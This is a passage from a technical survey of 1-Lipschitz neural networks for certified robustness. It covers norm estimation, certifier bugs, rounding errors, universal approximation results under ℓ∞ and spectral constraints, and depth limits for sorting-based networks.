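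Fourier methods need a lot of computation for large images, and many orthogonal layers lack features of ordinary convolutions, such as strides, which skip positions to reduce the image size. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) extends BCOP to support these features with a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) collects this and other ℓ2 layers in one software library. The library also replaces common components that break the Lipschitz limit. For example, it takes a weighted average of a layer's input and output, because adding them can double the Lipschitz constant.

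### Gradient attenuation and the failure of ReLU

A 1-Lipschitz layer can preserve or reduce the dual norm of the gradient during backpropagation, but it cannot increase it. Small reductions accumulate over many layers, an effect called gradient attenuation, and the whole network ends up much flatter than its Lipschitz bound of 1 allows. A flatter network has smaller margins, and the certificate still divides them by the full bound, so the certified radii are smaller.

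The matrices can attenuate the gradient, as in the ten rotations divided by 1.4, and so can the activations. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it blocks the gradient through every inactive unit.

Multiplying the layers' norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's matrix is a column with entries 1 and −1, whose ℓ∞ operator norm is 1. The second layer's matrix is the row (1, 1), whose norm is 2. The product bound is therefore 2, and any certified radius based on it is half what the true constant would give.

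Huster and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights or depth helps in ℓ∞. They take the network's slope along a straight line and add its total variation to its absolute values at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so the sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. For the function x, whose slope is always 1, the sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU never increases this sum, and a weighted combination multiplies it by at most the sum of the absolute weights. A ReLU network with an ℓ∞ product bound of k therefore has a sum of at most 2k, so |x| needs a bound of at least 2. A function that keeps oscillating, such as sin x, would need an infinite bound over the whole line.

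Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, which is false in general. For example, a 2×1 matrix of ones has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √2.

A theorem by Anil and colleagues covers ℓ2 directly. It considers networks with one output, weight matrices with ℓ2 norm at most 1, and activations that act on each coordinate separately, never decrease and are 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has Euclidean length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The proof works backwards from the output:

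1. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, and none of these factors can increase its length. For the final length to be 1, no factor can reduce it either.
2. The last weight matrix is a single row w of length 1. Multiplying each weight wᵢ by the slope sᵢ of its unit must leave the length at 1, so Σ(1 − sᵢ²)wᵢ² = 0.
3. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit either has slope 1 or has weight zero and does not affect the output.
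4. The units that matter are therefore linear, and the last two layers merge into one linear layer. Repeating the argument reduces the whole network to a single linear function.

The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear, so these networks cannot represent it. Attenuation also affects classifiers, although they do not need slope 1 everywhere. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits with the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant capped at 10, but the largest slopes they observed were closer to 8. About 10% of the units were always active and so behaved as linear functions. Without the constraint, almost no unit was active more than 40% of the time.

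The loss is larger on functions that need the full slope. In a test on cone-shaped functions, where a perfect fit scores 1, seven-layer ReLU networks scored 0.60 with 128 variables and 0.49 with 512. Activations that sort values instead of cutting them off preserve the gradient's length.

### When the computed constant is wrong

The ℓ∞ operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and the ℓ1 operator norm is the largest such sum in any column, so both are simple to compute. The ℓ2 operator norm is the largest singular value, which needs an iterative approximation when the matrix is big. The usual method, power iteration, approaches this value from below.

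Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector v by WᵀW, which turns v towards the direction that W stretches most, and then estimates the norm of W as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This estimate never exceeds the true norm. For a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, whose true norm is 1, starting from v = (0.1, 1) gives an estimate of 0.908 after five rounds, 0.942 after ten and 0.998 after twenty. Stopping after five rounds would make the certified radius 10% too large. Starting from (0, 1) would give 0.9 after any number of rounds.

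*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW, takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the same diagonal matrix, the estimates are 1.345 at the start, then 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Stopping early is safe because overestimating the norm only makes the radius too small.

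Tobler and colleagues also found several flaws in an earlier certifier, including the one behind the false certificates at radius 1.58. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which barely changes the network's true Lipschitz constant. A normalization bug made the certifier compute a tiny constant, and they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Another bug certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at every radius. Rounding could also reduce the computed constant to zero when the weights were very small.

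Correcting these errors need not greatly reduce the share of inputs certified. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier that uses exact fractions and proved its code correct. At radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of handwritten digits, compared with 95.76% for the original code on the same model. But the computation was slow, taking hours for a small CIFAR-10 network.

Even a correct certifier can issue false certificates if it ignores rounding inside the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. For normally trained networks, the search found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. But someone who controls the weights can cause failures at much larger radii. Murray added one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier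 and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic they left rounding errors large enough to invalidate 24 of the 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3. A similar change invalidated 7.9% of the certificates for a CIFAR-10 network.

Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for it. Murray computes a separate limit on the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger margin. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested, including one for a large table of particle-physics measurements.

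## Which Lipschitz functions the networks can approximate, norm by norm

Limiting every layer makes it easy to prove a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, but the limits may rule out functions we want the network to compute. Ideally, a family of 1-Lipschitz networks could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded domain arbitrarily well, a property called universal approximation of Lipschitz functions. Whether a family has this property depends on the activation, the number of outputs and the norm that limits the hidden layers.

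### Why the classical theorems do not settle the question

The classical universal approximation theorems, from around 1990, show that ordinary networks with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain arbitrarily closely. The theorems do not limit the weights, and a network whose values are close to a function's can still have very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 10.

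*Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Hong and Kratsios that ReLU networks can inherit the Lipschitz bound of the function they approximate. But a certificate needs a constant that we can prove for the trained network, and computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers (*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, 2026). The ℓ∞ product bound can exceed the true constant. The absolute value function is 1-Lipschitz, but this bound is at least 2 for every ReLU network that computes it. For certification, we therefore need to know which functions we can approximate with networks whose layer limits already guarantee a constant of 1.

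### The restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem

Anil and colleagues answered this question for sorting networks with a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a standard tool for showing that a family of functions can approximate all continuous ones. Their variant concerns 1-Lipschitz functions on a compact metric space, such as a closed and bounded set of inputs with distances in any of our norms. The family can approximate every such function if it has two properties:

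- Lattice property: if f and g belong to the family, so do their pointwise maximum and minimum.
- Two-point matching: for any two distinct points x and y, and any values a and b that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the family equals a at x and b at y.

The classical theorem requires a family that can match any two values, which no family of 1-Lipschitz functions can do. The restricted version requires only that the family match values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take.

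Let g be the 1-Lipschitz function to approximate, and let ε be the allowed error. The proof builds the approximation from minima and maxima.

1. Fix a point x. For every other point y, choose a function f_y from the family that agrees with g at both x and y. Two-point matching allows this because g is 1-Lipschitz.
2. Since f_y and g are both 1-Lipschitz and agree at y, f_y exceeds g by less than ε everywhere within ε/2 of y. Finitely many such balls cover the domain. The minimum of the corresponding functions, F_x, is below g + ε everywhere and still equals g at x.
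3. By the same reasoning, F_x is above g − ε everywhere within ε/2 of x. Build F_x for finitely many points x whose balls cover the domain, and take the maximum of these functions. It lies within ε of g everywhere.

This argument holds for any norm, so the norm matters only when we check whether a family of networks has the two properties.

### Sorting networks with row-sum limits

The MaxMin activation takes a pair of values and outputs the larger followed by the smaller. Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with constrained weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The first weight matrix must have an operator norm of at most 1 from ℓp to ℓ∞, which means that each row has a dual norm of at most 1. Every later matrix must have absolute row sums of at most 1. The theorem holds for every ℓp norm on the input, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the hidden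 layers always use ℓ∞.

As in the mixed-norm construction of the previous section, these limits make every such network 1-Lipschitz, because sorting cannot increase the largest coordinate change.

A linear function is enough for two-point matching. Suppose x − y = (0.3, −0.4). For ℓ2, the weights (0.6, −0.8) give a score difference of 0.5. For ℓ∞, (0, −1) gives 0.4, and for ℓ1, (1, −1) gives 0.7. In each case the weights have dual norm 1 and the score difference equals the distance between the points. Scaling the weights down gives any smaller difference, and changing the bias shifts both scores equally.

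The lattice property follows from running the networks for f and g side by side. The combined network stacks their first matrices and places their later matrices in separate diagonal blocks. Each row still contains the weights of only one network, so no row exceeds its limit. If one network is shallower, identity layers can be added to it, since sorting a sorted pair again has no effect. A final MaxMin turns the pair (f, g) into (max, min), and an output row of (1, 0) or (0, 1) picks one of them.

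These networks can also represent some functions exactly. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2021), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, prove this for every piecewise linear function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. Any such function is a maximum of minima of its linear pieces. Take a zigzag that rises with slope 1 until x = −1, falls with slope −1 until x = 1, and then rises again. It equals

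max(min(x + 2, −x), x − 2).

The first layer computes the three linear pieces, and two sorting steps combine them. For a function with m pieces, each on a convex region, Tanielian and colleagues give a network with depth 2⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 and at most 3m² + m − 1 hidden units.

The approximation theorem sets no limit on depth. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical theorem, which needs only two layers, and considers sorting a whole layer at once to reduce the number of layers.

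### Where the proof fails for spectral norms

Most ℓ2 designs limit the spectral norm of each matrix, which is its largest singular value. The proof then fails at the stacking step. Suppose f and g each have the first-layer row (1, 0). Stacking gives a matrix with two identical rows, whose absolute row sums are still 1. But it maps the input (1, 0) to (1, 1), which has length √2, so its spectral norm is √2. In general, stacking k copies of a value multiplies its ℓ2 norm by √k but leaves its ℓ∞ norm unchanged.

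Dividing the stacked matrix by √2 brings it back within the limit but makes the computed maximum √2 times too small. After ten nested comparisons, the result would be 32 times too small.

The failure of this proof does not mean that the networks fail. Anil and colleagues show that a spectral-norm network can represent |x| exactly:

1. Multiply x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which has length 1. The result is (x/√2, −x/√2).
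2. Apply MaxMin to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), which also has length 1. The result is |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

The ℓ∞ version uses the column (1, −1) and then the row (1, 0). Neither version satisfies the other's limits, since the column (1, −1) has spectral norm √2 and the row (1/√2, −1/√2) has an absolute sum of √2.

The spectral version loses no expressive power because it uses both outputs of MaxMin. MaxMin acts on a pair of values like folding a sheet of paper along the diagonal. Points on one side stay where they are, and points on the other side reflect across it, which preserves Euclidean length. If we first rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the fold becomes an absolute value applied to one coordinate. Anil and colleagues use this to show that, under spectral norm constraints, networks built on MaxMin and networks built on absolute values can compute the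 same functions.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues found no Lipschitz function that these sorting networks failed to approximate, but they left open the theoretical question of whether one exists. In the test on cone-shaped functions, where a perfect score is 1, seven-layer MaxMin networks with limited spectral norms scored 0.95 with 128 variables and 0.88 with 512. The ReLU networks scored much lower.

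### ReLU in residual networks

A residual layer adds a correction to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is ReLU and τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖², with ‖W‖ the spectral norm. To see why such a layer is 1-Lipschitz, take two inputs that differ by u. ReLU scales each coordinate of the difference Wu by some factor between 0 and 1. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the outputs differ by (I − τWᵀDW)u. The matrix τWᵀDW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so I − τWᵀDW has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and cannot make u longer.

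One such layer can compute a maximum. For a pair of values (s, t), set W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2. The layer outputs

(s + ReLU(t − s), t − ReLU(t − s)) = (max(s, t), min(s, t)).

For example, the pair (1, 3) becomes (3, 1). A single ReLU residual layer can therefore reproduce MaxMin, even though ReLU in an ordinary layer cannot fold its input.

Murari and colleagues use this step to prove two density theorems for scalar functions in ℓ2. In their Theorem 3.1, an affine map Q first expands the input to the hidden width, residual layers follow, and a row of ℓ2 norm 1 produces the output. In the proof, Q computes all the linear pieces of a function at once. A stack of k rows of norm 1 can have a spectral norm of up to √k, so the theorem leaves Q unconstrained and considers only the networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall, which cannot be identified from their layer norms.

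Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that residual layers are sufficient for expressivity. This evidence is weaker for existing designs because the implementations limit Q to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not show that networks with this limit are universal. They suggest leaving Q free and penalising steep slopes during training, but this does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1.

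Their Theorem 4.1 avoids the problem with a new architecture whose limits are all explicit. For d inputs, its hidden width is d + 3, which holds a copy of the input and three single numbers. To compute the zigzag, the network uses the copy of x to calculate x + 2 and −x, and stores their minimum. It then calculates x − 2 and takes the maximum of this and the stored value. A function with more pieces needs more layers but no more width. The width is 13 for a table with ten columns and 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image.

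Each of the three numbers counts as one block, and so does the copy of the input. For every block in a layer's output, the spectral norms of the matrices that feed it must sum to at most 1. This is the row-sum rule with blocks in place of single weights, so a layer can copy a block any number of times without exceeding the limit. Each block is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input in ℓ2, although the hidden vector as a whole may not be. The theorem therefore gives a Euclidean guarantee by applying the ℓ∞ rule between blocks.

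### Plain ReLU networks and the open question

*Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* proves that ordinary feed-forward ReLU networks whose layers are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, without residual layers or a new activation. This is consistent with the theorem in the previous section, which shows only that such networks cannot represent |x| exactly. The new construction may need arbitrarily many layers.

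The absolute value function shows how using many layers can help. If the number line is the horizontal axis of a plane, the task is to fold its right half onto its left half.

1. Applying ReLU to one coordinate pushes every point with a negative coordinate straight onto the line where that coordinate is zero. A rotation beforehand lets us choose this line. We add a large bias to the other coordinate so that ReLU leaves it unchanged.
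2. Choose a line through the origin at a small angle θ to the right half of the axis. The push turns the right half by θ and shortens it by a factor of cos θ. The left half does not move.
3. Repeat this n times with θ = 180°/n. The right half now lies on top of the left half, and its length has shrunk by a factor of cos(180°/n)ⁿ.

The position along the folded line equals |x| for negative x. For positive x, it is 0.61x after 10 bends, 0.95x after 100 and 0.995x after 1,000. Each bend of angle θ loses a fraction of about θ²/2. Doubling the number of bends halves θ, so the total loss roughly halves.

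The same method fails in ℓ∞, where a rotation by a small angle θ has an operator norm of about 1 + θ. To satisfy the ℓ∞ limit, we would have to divide by this factor at every step. Smaller steps don't help, because the product of these factors over a 180-degree turn approaches e^π, or about 23, as the steps shrink. This agrees with Huster and colleagues' result that ReLU networks with an ℓ∞ product bound of 1 cannot even approximate |x|.

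The new theorem also settles the question that Anil and colleagues left open. MaxMin turns the pair (x, 0) into (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)), so a MaxMin network can reproduce any ReLU network by pairing each unit with a zero and giving the second output zero weight. This adds rows and columns of zeros to the weight matrices, which does not change their spectral norms. Since ReLU networks with spectral-norm limits are universal, MaxMin networks with the same limits are too.

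The residual networks with Q limited to norm 1 are also universal. On a bounded domain, their layers can reproduce ReLU, reflections and shrinking along chosen directions, and these are enough to build any feed-forward ReLU network with spectral limits.

These results concern what some network can compute. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* states that the theorem does not show how well such networks train, so the theorem does not conflict with the poor ReLU results in experiments.

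### Functions that spectral MaxMin networks cannot represent exactly

A network with ℓ∞ limits can represent the earlier zigzag, max(min(x + 2, −x), x − 2), using only two sorting steps. No MaxMin network with spectral limits, of any depth, can represent it exactly on the interval from −10 to 10.

The zigzag's slope is always 1 or −1, so every layer must preserve length. As x increases, the last hidden layer's output must therefore move back and forth along a straight line, with its position matching the zigzag's value. MaxMin can make this output turn only where the two values in a pair are equal. Because MaxMin keeps each pair in order, the gap between the two values can shrink to zero only at an end of the segment the output covers, where the zigzag is at its highest or lowest. On this interval, the zigzag ranges from −8 to 8 but turns at the values 1 and −1, so the last MaxMin layer produces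 neither turn. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the input, which is a straight line with no turns.

Prach and Lampert reported in 2023 that MaxMin restricts the functions that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent, even with a single input. As a remedy, they proposed the N-activation, a zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1 and two trainable turning points. It is one of the spline activations, whose shape can change during training. According to Murari and colleagues, Neumayer and colleagues showed in 2023 that feed-forward networks with spline activations are as expressive as the sorting networks of Anil and colleagues.

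MaxMin networks with spectral constraints can still approximate the zigzag as closely as we like. But a function that takes two steps under one set of constraints may need a much larger network under another.

### Networks with several outputs

A classifier usually has one score per class, so its output is a vector. Murari and colleagues show in Lemma 5.1 that a family of ReLU residual networks can approximate every vector-valued 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ2, although Brau and colleagues describe universal approximation for vector outputs as unknown.

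The two statements are compatible because the networks in the lemma need not be 1-Lipschitz. The proof approximates each of the c outputs separately to within ε/√c and runs the c networks in parallel. This controls the error of the vector but not its slope. For example, the function that sends x to (x/√2, x/√2) is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. A scalar network that approximates x/√2 may have small ripples with slopes of up to 1. Where both outputs are this steep at the same x, the vector changes √2 times as fast as x. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), which runs scalar GroupSort networks in parallel in the same way, bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant for c outputs by √c times the constant of each output.

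This problem does not arise in ℓ∞, because the distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Anil and colleagues had already extended their theorem to vector outputs for this norm, so the gap that Brau and colleagues describe concerned only the Euclidean case. *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* has since closed that gap. It proves that, for any number of inputs and outputs, these networks can approximate a map arbitrarily well, uniformly on bounded sets, exactly when the map is 1-Lipschitz.

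This question matters less for certified classification than the factor √c suggests. A certificate compares only two scores at a time, so for a margin m, the certified ℓ2 radius is m/√2 if the score vector is 1-Lipschitz and m/2 if only the individual scores are. Relying on scalar theorems therefore reduces the certified radius by a factor of √2, regardless of the number of classes.

### How network size grows with the number of inputs

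A universality theorem guarantees that an accurate enough network exists but does not give its size. González-Sanz and colleagues calculate the size for MaxMin networks with q inputs and absolute row sums of at most 1 in every hidden layer. To reach an error of ε, the network needs on the order of ε^(−q/α) weights and biases, where α measures the smoothness of the target function (α = 1 if its first derivative is bounded, and α = 2 if its second derivative is bounded too).

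The table gives the factor by which the number of weights grows when we halve the error.

| Inputs q | Smoothness α = 1 | Smoothness α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10^925 | about 10^462 |

For α = 1, a network can keep a fixed width and grow only in depth. Its depth must grow at least in proportion to log(1/ε), even if the network is very wide. For smoother targets, wider and shallower networks can reach the same rate.

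The Lipschitz constant of these networks stays below a fixed number C as the error shrinks, but C can be larger than 1, in which case a certificate would have to divide the margin by C. The earlier construction by Tanielian and colleagues keeps the constant at exactly 1, but their bound on the number of hidden units is of order (2√d/ε)^(d²) for d inputs and error ε. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is about 640,000 units for two inputs and 10^180 for ten, compared with 100 and 10^10 under the 2026 rate.

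González-Sanz and colleagues prove that the 2026 rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors for networks with limits of this kind. We can see why with a counting argument. If we divide the unit cube into small cubes with sides of length 4ε and place in each a cone of height 2ε that points either up or down, every choice of directions gives a 1-Lipschitz function. Two functions that differ in any cube are 4ε apart at its centre, so no single network can approximate both to within ε. The network's weights must therefore store one bit for each of the (1/(4ε))^q cubes. With ten inputs and an error of 0.05, that is almost ten million bits.

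Changing the norm does not remove this growth. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) proves that N well-chosen sample points give an error of order N^(−1/d) on any compact metric space of doubling dimension d. The doubling dimension describes how many more balls we need to cover a region when we halve their radius. In ordinary k-dimensional space, it is proportional to k in every norm.

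But the dimension that matters can be smaller than the number of inputs. If the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface, a classifier needs accurate scores only near that surface. The certificate still covers changes that leave the surface, because it uses only the margin at the data point and a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere. Requiring the constant to hold everywhere does not further restrict the scores near the surface, because any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a subset extends to the whole space with the same constant.

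### Accuracy and margins

With two classes, only the sign of the score affects the prediction, so a classifier does not have to reproduce a particular score function. If an accurate classifier has a Lipschitz constant of one million, dividing its score by one million gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier with the same predictions and certified radii.

Béthune and colleagues showed in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz functions can realise any decision boundary. One such function scores each point by its signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. If two points are on the same side, their scores differ by at most the distance between them, by the triangle inequality. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z. Their scores then differ by the sum of their distances to the boundary, which is at most the sum of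 their distances to z, and this equals the distance between the two points. The argument works in every norm.

The signed distance also gives the largest possible certificates, because the certified radius at a point, which is the absolute value of the score, equals the distance to the boundary in the chosen norm. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, networks that aim for this property in ℓ2 by requiring the gradient to have length exactly 1 rather than at most 1.

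The approximation theorems also apply in this setting. If a 1-Lipschitz network is within ε of the signed distance to the decision boundary everywhere, it can misclassify only points within ε of the boundary, and its certified radius at any other point is at most ε smaller than the true distance. A network that only has to certify large radii can therefore have a larger error and be much smaller. With α = 1 and ten inputs, allowing an error of 0.2 instead of 0.1 divides the required number of weights by about a thousand.

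The 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore does not limit accuracy in principle, but it ties the size of the margins to distances in the data. Suppose points from different classes are always at least 2r apart. If each class's score is minus the distance to its nearest data point, every score is 1-Lipschitz and every data point has a margin of at least 2r. The certified radius is half the margin, so it is at least r for any number of classes. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for both of two points from different classes exactly 2r apart, because their certified balls would overlap and require two different predictions at the midpoint.

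The value of r depends on the norm. If the closest two points from different classes differ by (0.3, −0.4), no classifier can label both correctly and certify both at a radius above 0.35 in ℓ1, 0.25 in ℓ2 or 0.2 in ℓ∞. A trained classifier may fall well short of these radii. A loss that rewards only correct predictions does not push the boundary away from the data. According to González-Sanz and colleagues, Béthune and colleagues also studied how the choice of training loss affects the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

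## Depth limits in the maximum norm and networks built on sorting

A ReLU network with ℓ∞ limits on its layers cannot approximate even |x|. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with another activation, such as |x| itself, still cannot closely approximate the maximum of two or more inputs. Their result covers all "standard Lipschitz networks", in which every weight matrix has absolute row sums of at most 1 and every activation is a 1-Lipschitz function of a single number. On some datasets, the certified ℓ∞ radius of these networks is at most 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs, even though a radius of 1/2 is possible.

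### The 1/(2d) limit

If every feature is either 0 or 1, two different records differ by exactly 1 in each feature where they disagree, so the ℓ∞ distance between them is always 1. The nearest-point classifier from the previous section therefore certifies every record at a radius of 1/2, whatever their labels.

Now label a record positive if at least one feature is 1, which is the logical OR. A standard Lipschitz network with one score per class cannot certify every record at a radius above 1/(2d):

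1. Pair the all-zero record with each of the d records that contain a single 1. Each feature changes in exactly one pair, so its changes add up to 1 over the d pairs.
2. A unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the features, with absolute weights that sum to at most 1. Its changes over the d pairs therefore also add up to at most 1.
3. A 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any of these changes. The total stays at or below 1 in every later layer, and so for each class score.
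4. The changes in the two scores add up to at most 2 over the d pairs, so in some pair they add up to at most 2/d.
5. The records in that pair have different labels. To classify both correctly, the score changes must be at least as large as the two margins combined, so one margin is at most 1/d. The certified radius is half the margin, or 1/(2d).

The proof works for every elementwise activation because step 3 requires only that the activation never enlarge a difference. The true maximum of the features changes by 1 in each pair, for a total of d, while the network's output changes by at most 1 in total over all the pairs.

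The theorem holds for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones, including AND, majority and parity. For some of these functions, the dataset in the proof grows exponentially with d, but d + 1 records are enough to prove a weaker limit of 1/d.

For OR, a single linear layer reaches the limit, so adding layers cannot increase the smallest certified radius. The score (x1 + … + xd − 1/2)/d is −1/(2d) at the all-zero record and at least 1/(2d) at every other record.

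An image of a handwritten digit usually has 28×28 = 784 pixels, which gives a limit of 1/1568, or about 0.0006. This is about a sixth of a grey level, far below the usual ℓ∞ test radius of 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the theorem helps explain why standard Lipschitz networks do poorly on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But in the OR dataset a single pixel can decide the class, whereas images of different digits usually differ in many pixels. The same proof gives a limit for real images. If a standard Lipschitz network correctly classifies every image in a set of pairs from two classes, and no pixel changes by more than 0.3 on average over the pairs, then the average certified radius of the images is at most 0.15. This limit is much less severe than 0.0006, but still below 0.3.

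### A limit on certificates

The theorem limits the radius that we can prove from the layer constraints. The true distance to the decision boundary may be larger. With two inputs, for example, a network with absolute-value activations can use the formula

max(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 + |x1 − x2|/2.

The rows of the first layer, (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), satisfy the limit. The output row (1, 1) has a sum of 2, so we must halve it, and the network then computes half the maximum of its inputs. If we subtract 1/4, the score is −1/4 at (0, 0) and 1/4 at the other three records. The certified radius is therefore 1/4, which equals the limit for d = 2. But the score changes sign only where the larger input equals 1/2, so the true distance to the boundary is 1/2 at all four records.

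*Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (Eckstein, 2020) confirms that the limits on individual layers cause the loss of expressive power. ReLU networks with one hidden layer can approximate every L-Lipschitz function, in any norm, if only the network as a whole must be L-Lipschitz, though it is hard to check that a trained network meets this requirement. The proof shrinks the target function slightly and smooths it, then approximates both its values and its partial derivatives. Because the function was shrunk, small errors in the slope don't push the network's Lipschitz constant above L.

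A more careful bound can recover some of the loss. In *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the fact that ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) are never both positive, so they count at most one unit from each such pair when computing a layer's spectral norm. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this gives the correct constant of 1, while the ordinary product bound gives 2. They prove that deep ReLU networks can approximate sufficiently smooth functions to any accuracy while this bound stays fixed.

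Their result is for ℓ2, and the same trick does not fix the two-input maximum in ℓ∞. In the formula above, (x1 + x2)/2 and |x1 − x2|/2 can both be positive, so the output row still sums to 2. Zhang and colleagues expect that careful bounding methods could fall outside their theorem but would make certification less efficient.

### Order statistics

The k-th largest coordinate of a vector is a 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞. On a record of zeros and ones, it equals 1 if at least k features are 1, and 0 otherwise. By the same pairing argument, there are two records between which this value changes by 1 but the network's output changes by at most 1/d. The network's errors at the two records must add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least

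1/2 − 1/(2d).

This is 0.45 for ten inputs and 0.499 for 784. A constant output of 1/2 never has an error above 0.5 on inputs between 0 and 1, so with many inputs even the best standard network barely improves on it.

Zhang and colleagues show that the error is at least 0.05 throughout some cube with sides of at least 0.1, not just at isolated points. But with many inputs, such a cube may occupy a tiny share of the space, so a network can still have a small average error on random points.

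For a single input the lower bound is zero, which agrees with an earlier result by Neumayer and colleagues that networks with a suitable three-piece linear activation can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. They left the case of several inputs open. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for ℓ∞, these networks cannot approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, even with only two inputs.

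This also shows that gradient attenuation cannot fully explain why ReLU fails. The absolute value does not attenuate the gradient, yet networks that use it cannot compute a maximum under ℓ∞ limits. These networks can compute a maximum under spectral limits because they are as expressive there as MaxMin networks. The equivalence between spline and sorting networks in the previous section therefore cannot extend to ℓ∞ limits.

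### How deep a MaxMin network must be

MaxMin escapes the 1/(2d) limit because each of its outputs depends on two numbers. When both numbers change, the larger one changes by at most the sum of the two changes. The total in step 3 can therefore double at each MaxMin activation. A network with M layers has M − 1 such activations, so its total is at most 2^(M−1), and its error on any order statistic is at least

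1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d,

however wide the network is. Each extra layer doubles the term being subtracted, and the bound reaches zero only when M is at least log₂ d + 1.

This number of layers, rounded up, is enough to compute the maximum. The network compares values in pairs, so each MaxMin activation halves the number of candidates. Ten values become five, then three, two and one, which takes four activations and a final output layer. For the other order statistics, Zhang and colleagues use a 1983 sorting method by Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, which also needs a depth proportional to log d.

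| Inputs d | Minimum error on the maximum, elementwise activations | Minimum error on the maximum, four MaxMin layers | MaxMin layers needed for the exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 784 | 0.499 | 0.495 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 0.4998 | 0.4987 | 13 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work used MaxMin networks with at most four layers because deeper ones were hard to train. On images, these networks are hardly better at computing a maximum than networks with elementwise activations.

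Representing arbitrary Boolean functions takes much more depth. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of MaxMin layers must grow in proportion to d:

1. If a unit's output changes by a full 1 between two records, every input with a non-zero weight must also change by a full 1, because the absolute weights sum to at most 1. We can then give all the weight to one of these inputs, with the right sign, and ignore the others.
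2. Repeating this throughout the network leaves each MaxMin output as a constant, a copy or negation of an earlier value, or an AND or OR of two such values. The network has become a logic circuit with two-input gates.
3. Tracing back from a single output, a circuit with M layers has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. Shannon showed in 1942 that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d.

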